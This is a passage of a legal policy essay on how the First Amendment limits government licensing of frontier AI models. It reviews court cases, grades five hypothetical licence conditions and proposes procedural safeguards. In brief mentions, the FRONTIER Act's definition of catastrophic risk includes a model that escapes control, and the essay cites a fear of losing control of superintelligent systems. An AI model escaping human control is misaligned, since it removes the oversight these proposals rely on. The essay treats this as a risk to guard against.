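Even if a model's answers are speech, a government could try to rely on *Red Lion* to regulate them. The Supreme Court has twice refused to extend that case to newer media. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), which concerned a law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations, the Court held that the looser standard for broadcasting depended on the physical limits of the airwaves, which cable does not share. It added that a badly working market was not enough to justify that standard.

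In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sending indecent material to minors over the internet because it would have kept a great deal of lawful speech from adults. The Court found that the internet had none of the features that had justified special treatment for broadcasting, including a long history of regulation and the original scarcity of frequencies. The internet was hardly scarce, since anyone with a telephone line could publish on it.

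The shortage of chips and electricity is like Coase's shortage of newsprint, because buyers compete for chips with money and one developer's data centre does not interfere with another's answers. A government lawyer could argue that few companies can get enough chips or electricity to train a frontier model, but in *Tornillo* the Court had already refused to treat high costs as a reason for a right of reply. If Congress began to ration chips, the government would at least be deciding who could speak, which is the part of *Red Lion* that *Tornillo* did not reject. Even so, a shortage the government was responsible for would be a poor excuse for controlling speech.

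A licence has the same problem. Justice White gave some weight to the fact that established stations owed their position to the government's original choice. If only five companies could get an AI licence, they would be privileged in the same way, and officials might then ask them for something in return. That argument is circular, because the licence itself would have created the scarcity used to justify its conditions.

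The dominance of a few firms is a better argument for regulation, because *Turner* allowed some regulation on this ground. A cable company owned the wire into the house and could cut off a local station by refusing to carry it. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny to the duty to carry local stations, since the duty did not depend on what they said, and upheld it in 1997 by five votes to four. No chatbot has that kind of control over its users, who can open a rival in another window. A phone maker that allowed only one chatbot would have that control. *Turner* would then support a rule that the phone must let people install other chatbots, but not a rule about what any chatbot says on immigration.

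### The test and the reason for the rule

Without the broadcast exception, a court would usually choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein would apply intermediate scrutiny to most safety rules, which would require the government's interest to be unrelated to suppressing expression. Intermediate scrutiny fits output that has an effect without anyone reading it, such as a working computer virus or a protein design sent to a laboratory. It fits less well when the harm comes from what a person learns or believes after reading the output.

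The Supreme Court's most recent guidance on security comes from *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025). Congress had ordered the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or lose access to American app stores and hosting. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech, and unanimously upheld it. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's aim of stopping China from collecting data on some 170 million American users did not depend on what anyone said on TikTok.

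The government had also argued that China might secretly manipulate what users saw. The Court declined to rely on this argument and held that Congress would have passed the law over the data concerns alone. Justice Gorsuch explained in a separate opinion why the manipulation argument worried him: "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The case therefore supports a licence that protects model weights from foreign spies much more than one that protects the public from a persuasive chatbot. The justices also said they had relied on the public record, not the government's classified evidence. The Commerce Department would have found it harder to rely on a public record, since it gave Anthropic only verbal evidence in June 2026.

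A security law can survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court applied a demanding test and still let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations.

A licence raises a further problem because it requires permission in advance. Mark and Scher think courts would treat an approval scheme for models as an administrative prior restraint, which can be lawful if its procedures are sound. They expect courts to be stricter with a scheme that classified AI research as secret, and to require the government to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

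### A licence with five conditions

Suppose Congress required a licence for frontier models and attached five conditions. The odds below are judgements, and they assume careful drafting and even-handed enforcement. An official who used a lawful condition to punish a critic would still face a retaliation claim like the one Anthropic won before Judge Lin.

| Condition | Wording | Likely test | Probable result |
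|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | The model gives a novice no material help with a mass-casualty weapon | Intermediate scrutiny, or strict scrutiny if the court treats answers as the developer's speech | Survives, about 9 chances in 10 |
| Safety tests | The developer publishes which dangerous abilities it tested for, how, and with what results | One of the two milder tests for commercial speech | Survives, about 7 in 10 |
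| Suicide safeguards | The model does not encourage self-harm by users it knows to be minors, and refers them to a crisis line | Strict scrutiny, or intermediate if the court follows recent cases on minors | Survives, about 6 in 10 |
| Voting information | The model gives the dates, hours and deadlines that election offices publish, or refers the user to the office | Strict scrutiny, perhaps relaxed | Survives, about 6 in 10 |
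| Political balance | The model gives fair weight to both sides of political questions | Strict scrutiny | Fails, about 19 in 20 |

### Help with mass-casualty weapons

The government's strongest argument for a licence condition is that it concerns what a model enables people to do. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein compare such a condition to a ban on outdoor fires, a comparison the Supreme Court later used for other laws in *Chiles*. They would even let a regulator keep a model off the market if no reliable safeguard exists for it. Paradis, who wants strict scrutiny for language models, agrees that courts would have grounds to uphold a ban on instructions for crimes such as making illegal drugs.

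A developer would reply that an explanation of how a nerve agent works is information, and that much of it is in university textbooks. But in 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The episode shows that a judge may block publication when the feared harm is large enough, but that such an order is pointless once the information is public.

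The condition therefore needs to be worded to test how much help the model adds, for example by checking whether novices with the model get further than novices with a search engine. A condition against "dangerous chemistry" would also apply to students and might fail in court. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein also accept that a court should strike down a standard deliberately set so high that no model could pass, or a policy of rejecting every application unread. Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people, shows how a law's wording can put a popular aim at risk. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the ban in July 2026, and Masnick and Gellis, who think such tools should be shunned, ran a post calling the law far too broad.

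### Published safety tests

A law that requires an AI company to publish information compels speech, so the First Amendment applies even if the law doesn't regulate the model's answers. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three possible tests. Courts ordinarily apply strict scrutiny to a law that tells a speaker what to say. If the required words are commercial speech, a court may apply the *Central Hudson* test, named after a 1980 case, which asks whether the duty directly serves a substantial government interest and goes no further than necessary. The mildest test, from the 1985 case *Zauderer*, allows a law to require purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to the government's interest and not unduly burdensome.

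Businesses used to expect courts to apply *Zauderer* to disclosure rules, but the Supreme Court made that less certain in 2018. It struck down a California law that required notices from centres that counsel pregnant women against abortion, partly because abortion is controversial. Since then the Ninth Circuit has let a city require phone retailers to tell buyers about radiation guidelines, but has blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they handle hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a requirement that online services assess the risks their products posed to children, because companies would have had to give opinions on which content was harmful.

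California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data, is the first test for AI. xAI sued, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he reasoned that the summaries are commercial speech because they help people choose between models. But he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test rather than *Zauderer*, and warned that xAI might still win later. On 18 November xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse him, and *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) found no decision ten days later. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI would bring down similar laws elsewhere.

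Safety tests are a better subject for disclosure than most. A developer that has run a test knows the score, and a customer deciding whether to trust the model has an interest in knowing it too. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that transparency helps people both as consumers and as citizens. The consumer argument is legally safer, because commercial speech is speech connected with a sale.

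A disclosure condition would become legally risky if it asked for forecasts or moral judgements. On 9 November the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but paused its demand for reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The results of a completed safety test are similar to a count of a company's own emissions, but an estimate of how likely a model is to cause a disaster is more like a report on climate risk. The court may have had other reasons for treating the reports differently, but a careful legislature would ask for the test results and not the estimate.

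### Suicide safeguards for minors

The government has a compelling interest in preventing children's deaths. A condition that bars AI from encouraging children to self-harm also takes no side in a public debate, so it is the kind of rule that Justice Kagan thought courts might review less strictly. A developer is unlikely to say that such encouragement is part of its editorial outlook.

The strongest objection to such laws is that they tend to restrict too much speech. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law that barred social media platforms from using features that could cause a user to commit suicide, buy drugs or develop an eating disorder. MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules* quotes the judge's finding that the law's provisions "clearly impose content-based restrictions on speech". A platform cannot know in advance which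 post will harm which reader, so it would have to remove almost anything sad. A chatbot under a vague duty might likewise refuse to talk to a grieving teenager, or to one writing an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, which could leave some children worse off.

Courts have been more willing to let states restrict what minors see since June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, but the case concerned material that states may already keep from minors, and conversation about suicide is not in that category. A year later, the Sixth Circuit upheld Ohio's limits on minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis carry a post arguing that the ruling relied on horror stories and ignored contrary evidence.

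Requiring a referral to a crisis line imposes a separate duty to speak. A judge blocked Colorado's requirement that social media companies tell minors about the health effects of their products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). The trade group NetChoice has since sued over a similar law in New York. A requirement to give a telephone number is easier to defend than those warnings because it does not require a company to agree that its product is harmful. Limiting the condition to users known to be minors avoids checking every adult's age, but it misses children who lie about theirs.

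### Accurate voting information

The First Amendment has no general exception for false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, partly because people could correct such lies themselves. Lies about voting are different, because a voter who is told the wrong date and turns up a day late can no longer vote. In a 2018 case about clothing at polling places, the Court remarked that a state may forbid messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote.

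However, chatbots usually get polling dates wrong by accident, so this remark does not quite cover them. The condition would also require a statement about something other than the developer's own product, which probably puts it outside *Zauderer*. And the government could advertise the right dates itself, an alternative the Court mentioned when it struck down California's notices about abortion. But an advertisement does not reach people at the moment a chatbot misinforms them, and the developer can always comply by sending users to the election office. A company would also struggle to explain what idea the condition stops it from expressing.

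That defence no longer works if the condition expands from dates and deadlines to "accurate information about elections". An official would then decide what a chatbot says about whether fraud changed a result. Barthold asks readers to imagine a president who requires models to agree that the 2020 election was stolen. A condition that broad should fail in court under any president, and its chance of surviving would be close to that of a political balance condition.

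### Political balance

Supporters of a duty to balance can make a serious case, because millions of people ask a handful of chatbots about politics and few would notice a slant. The duty would also apply equally to left and right, as the Fairness Doctrine did.

*Red Lion* still covers broadcasters, but *Moody* leaves little room to extend it further. Texas defended its social media law as a way to correct a bias against conservatives. The Court held that the government may not adjust the mix of private speech to suit its own idea of balance. It did not need to choose a level of scrutiny because this aim failed even intermediate scrutiny. The dispute over whether a model's answers are speech therefore matters least for rules about their political content. Such rules would also fail the test that Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein propose, which requires an interest unrelated to suppressing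 expression.

An official would also struggle, as the FCC did, to decide what counts as an issue and what counts as balance. The official would have to examine far more than a station's log of what it had aired, because a chatbot's record would run to billions of private conversations, many with users who asked for only one side.

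## Safeguards that would make an AI licence harder to misuse

Even a lawful licence condition can give an official a way to pressure the developer. A ban on helping novices with mass-casualty weapons would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, but it would not stop an official from leaving a critic's application unanswered for a year. Procedure therefore matters as much as the condition's wording, and the courts worked out much of that procedure in cases about film censorship.

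### Maryland's film board

In the early 1960s, Maryland required a licence from its State Board of Censors to show any film other than a newsreel. The board approved films that were "moral and proper". Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore cinema without submitting it. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but prosecuted and convicted him anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

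The problem was the procedure. Maryland's film board could take as long as it liked. If it refused a film, the exhibitor had to persuade a judge that the First Amendment protected the film, and could not show it while the case went on. In the only case with a recorded timetable, the first court ruling took four months and the final one six. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case, so the board had probably also blocked lawful films whose exhibitors never appealed.

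The justices thought such surrender likely. A cinema owner may not have enough riding on one film to pay for a long lawsuit, which makes the censor's opinion final in practice. They also expected a censor to care less than a judge about free expression, because "the censor's business is to censor". They allowed a state to license films in advance only under these rules:

1. The censor must prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film.
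2. Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either license the film or ask a court to stop it.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The justices set no specific time limit, but they offered as a model a New York law on obscene books that provided for a hearing within a day and a ruling within two days of the hearing. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a Chicago ordinance that gave film censors 50 to 57 days before they had to go to court. Justices Douglas and Black thought film censorship was unlawful no matter how quick the process was.

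The Commerce Department's June 2026 order took Claude Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, and the department never put its evidence before a judge. The *Freedman* rules would have required it to do so quickly or let the model back on the market.

Courts may not apply those rules to AI, though. Mark and Scher expect a lawful model licence to need clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government, but they add that a content-neutral scheme need not meet these requirements. That slightly overstates the exemption, because the 2002 decision on park permits that they cite still required adequate standards and effective court review. In 1990 several justices also said that Dallas did not have to go to court first under its licensing law for sex businesses. They reasoned that an owner whose whole business depends on a licence already has enough reason to sue,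 and judges might think the same of a frontier developer.

Congress could write the stricter procedure into a statute even if the courts don't require it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licence for weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because a licence designed that way could survive a later ruling that weights are speech.

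### Standards, reasons and partial permission

The U.S. Supreme Court found Lakewood's ordinance unconstitutional even though the mayor had to give a reason for refusing a newspaper box. The Court held that neither stated reasons nor a speedy appeal can replace a standard, because a judge needs something to compare the reasons with. A weekly paper on a tight budget may also give in or close before any court rules.

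The majority also noted that the mayor could grant a permit and then, without explanation, put the box somewhere nobody could reach. The AI equivalent is permission to release a model to only a handful of customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Standards that cover only refusals would leave officials free to choose the customers.

### Threats and favours

In *Bantam Books* (1963), a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors but could not itself punish anyone. The U.S. Supreme Court looked at the commission's authority, its letters and the distributors' reaction, and concluded that the distributors had not complied voluntarily. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same reasoning to a regulator with a great deal of power. It asked whether someone in the recipient's position could reasonably take the official's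 conduct as a threat meant to punish or suppress speech.

The NRA's complaint shows how little an official may need to say to make a licensed company drop a client. In February 2018 the chairman of Lockton, which administered the NRA's insurance, called the NRA in distress and said Lockton would cut all ties because it feared losing its licence in New York. In April Maria Vullo, the state's financial regulator, sent letters that merely "encouraged" insurers and banks to review their links with the NRA. Lockton and two insurers later promised the state that they would not provide any insurance the NRA endorsed, even if it was lawful.

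The justices treated the alleged offer to Lloyd's of London, another insurer, as coercive whether they viewed it as a threat or an inducement. That matters for AI because an official can offer a friendly developer a fast review as easily as threaten an unfriendly one with a slow review.

The rule has been a disappointing remedy, however. Wikipedia's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* records that a federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 2025, holding that Vullo was immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. The rule also depends on the victim finding out. The NRA knew that it had lost its insurers, but a chatbot's users would not know that an official had asked its maker to tone down an answer.

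### Proposals for AI

Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to use content-neutral safety tests, to spell out which information counts as high-risk, and to get a new statute from Congress instead of stretching an old one. They suggest using the safety policies that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish as templates, though incomplete ones. Mark (2025), summarising the project in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, calls the analysis a starting point. Mark and Scher also concede that training a model to be safe can strengthen some of its political biases. Even a neutral test for weapons knowledge could therefore shift a model's political answers without anybody intending it.

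Others focus on the government's conduct. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict a model, along with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would apply whatever legal authority officials used. That matters because the June directive apparently rested on export law, so a statute that covered only AI licences would not have applied to it.

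A congressional override gives limited protection. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress has generally needed to pass a new law to cancel an executive decision, and the president can veto that law, as Reagan vetoed the Fairness Doctrine bill. The safeguard would work better if a restriction lapsed after a set time unless Congress voted to extend it.

In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected expression. He considers limits on officials as urgent as limits on developers.

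The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, is more detailed. It would have a new under secretary at the Commerce Department license private organisations to check how the largest developers manage catastrophic risk. Its definition of that risk is admirably narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion of damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon in ways not publicly available, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The definition excludes information that anyone can find in similar form elsewhere, which would protect much textbook chemistry.

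The bill would also require the department to make its rules through public notice and comment, and developers to publish their safety policies. Expert panels would advise on granting and revoking the checkers' licences. Officials would have to review the size thresholds every two years and publish their reasons.

The bill is much looser where it requires checkers to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as benefits that outweigh the risk. An official who weighs a chatbot's benefits has to decide what it is good for, and that decision could depend on the official's opinion of its answers. The under secretary could also revoke a checker's licence for approving a model that fell short, so an official who wanted to influence a developer could pressure its checker, much as Vullo allegedly pressured the NRA's insurers.

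Conner calls the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced at about the same time, early attempts to address the problem. Neither appears to have moved beyond introduction.

### The safeguards against four past abuses

The table gives a judgement of whether each safeguard would have stopped the removal of Robert Shuler's station, the Democrats' letters of 1964, the Nixon White House's threats and the FCC's early review of ABC. The broadcasting equivalent of a narrow capability test is a test of technical features such as a station's frequency and transmitting power.

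| Safeguard | Shuler, 1931 | Letters, 1964 | Nixon, 1969–1973 | ABC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical criteria | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Published reasons | No | No | No | No, but they would help in court |
| Fixed deadlines | No | No | A little | Yes, if they also ruled out early reviews |
| Independent panel | Only if its findings were binding | No | Partly | Only if both parties had to agree |
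| Ban on output conditions | Yes, if it covered past broadcasts | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Government must go to court first | Perhaps | No | A little | Probably |

Requiring published reasons would have done the least to prevent misuse. The radio commission openly explained why it closed Shuler's station, and the appeals court agreed with it. In 1964 and in most of Nixon's dealings with the networks, no official made a decision that needed a reason. Published reasons are useful mainly as evidence. For example, Judge AliKhan could compare the FCC's explanation for reviewing ABC with the date of the president's post.

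Deadlines would not have saved Shuler either, since the commission could have refused him on time. They might have shortened the *Washington Post*'s expensive defence of its Florida licences. A fixed renewal schedule, with no power to call in licences early, would have stopped the FCC from using early renewal against ABC. Deadlines matter more for AI, because a developer cannot sell an unreleased model while it waits for a licence.

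The record of independent bodies is mixed. The radio commission had members from both parties, yet it overruled an examiner who wanted to renew Shuler's licence. If his finding had bound the commissioners, the station would have stayed on the air. An FCC staff office ordered the ABC review. Requiring a vote from each party for such an order would probably have blocked it, because the only Democratic commissioner opposed the review. But this rule would also let one party block a justified order, and a president could defeat it by leaving seats empty.

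Narrow licensing criteria and a ban on output conditions would have done the most to prevent the misuse of broadcast licences. The 1964 letters worked because stations had a duty to air opposing views, and without that duty stations could have ignored the letters. If licences had depended only on technical matters, Charles Colson's reminders to the networks would have carried much less weight, though Nixon could still have used cable policy against the networks.

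A ban on censorship has to be specific to work. Congress forbade censorship by the licensor in 1927, but the judges in Shuler's case got round the ban by holding that a review of past broadcasts was not censorship. The same ban was in force when the FCC ordered the ABC review. An AI version would need to cover a model's past answers and any promise a developer "volunteers" to get approval, as Skydance did over CBS. It should also cover the documents in which developers set out a model's values. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, considers these the most powerful point for shaping a model's behaviour, and warns that rules about their contents run into the First Amendment.

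These two safeguards have a drawback. Under a purely technical licence, the owners of WLBT, a Mississippi station that excluded black viewers from its programmes, would have kept the station. A ban on output conditions would keep requirements for suicide safeguards and accurate polling dates out of an AI licence. Congress could still require both by ordinary law, enforced in court after a breach. A developer would then have to answer for a harmful reply to a child, but would not need an official to approve its model's replies before each release.

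### Secrecy, speed and independence

Officials have good reason to keep the questions in a security test secret, which makes court review awkward. Mark and Scher point out that prosecutors often avoid trials over leaked secrets because a trial might reveal more of them. But officials can publish the abilities they test for, the procedure and each decision, and a judge can examine the rest in private. The public would have to trust the judge about the test itself, which is better than having to trust the licensor.

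Fixed criteria also go out of date. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. This threshold is easy to measure and doesn't depend on anyone's opinions, so it leaves little room for favouritism. But the under secretary could only raise it, and better methods may let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing. Any change would also take effect at least 180 days after officials published it, and in that time a company like OpenAI could release two or more new flagship models. Mark and Scher fear that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI.

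A statute could deal with part of this by listing the dangers and letting experts update the tests. A new test would apply to every developer from a stated date, so that nobody could write one for a particular company. Officials still could not act on a danger that Congress had not foreseen, such as a new kind of weapon. The temporary power that Conner proposes would be most useful in that case.

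A regulator's independence is harder to legislate. The radio commission tended to favour the big networks, and an AI regulator that hires from a few companies could come to favour them too. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring the checkers to be independent of the AI industry. It does less to limit White House influence, because the Commerce Secretary, whose department sent Anthropic the June letter, would appoint the under secretary.

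The hardest problem is that officials can pressure a company without a licence. Carr's remarks about Jimmy Kimmel involved no order, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because officials asked. The networks did not sue Colson after he visited them, even though the Supreme Court had already decided *Bantam Books*. A company that depends on the government for contracts, chips or mergers will often compromise quietly rather than sue.

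Disclosure is the most practical safeguard. Congress could require officials to record every request to change or delay a model and to publish the record within a few weeks, with security details removed. A dishonest official could still make a request by telephone and not record it, but the omission would be a breach of the law, which gives the company's staff a specific violation to report.

### The danger of a licence that is too weak

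Strict safeguards could also let a dangerous model through. Mark and Scher note that governments tend to regulate after a disaster, as the United States did when it created its aviation agency in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. They argue that waiting for a disaster may be too late for AI, because people might not be able to recover from losing control of a system more intelligent than they are. Conner, who distrusts the present administration, agrees that the government may need to restrict a model at short notice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who generally supports broad free-speech protections, goes further in *The Once and Future Fable 5* (2026). He expects court rulings that seem unacceptable to be "worked around, overridden or ignored" if the stakes are high enough.

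The argument strongly supports giving officials power over dangerous capabilities, because nobody can reverse a pandemic, while speakers can at least partly recover from a wrongful refusal. It does not justify political conditions, because officials can find out whether a model can design a pathogen without knowing what it says about immigration. Narrow criteria and a ban on output conditions therefore reduce safety very little. The main trade-off comes from deadlines and the burden of proof, which may force a release while the evidence is still unclear.

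The acceptable risk should depend on whether the developer can withdraw the model. If officials miss a deadline for a model that stays on its developer's servers, it could reasonably go on sale while they continue to investigate, since the developer can still switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours. Published weights can't be recalled because other people keep their copies, so the law could let officials hold the release until a judge has ruled, provided that they go to court within days. *Freedman* allows a short hold of this kind, since the justices let a state briefly keep a film off the screen while a court decided.
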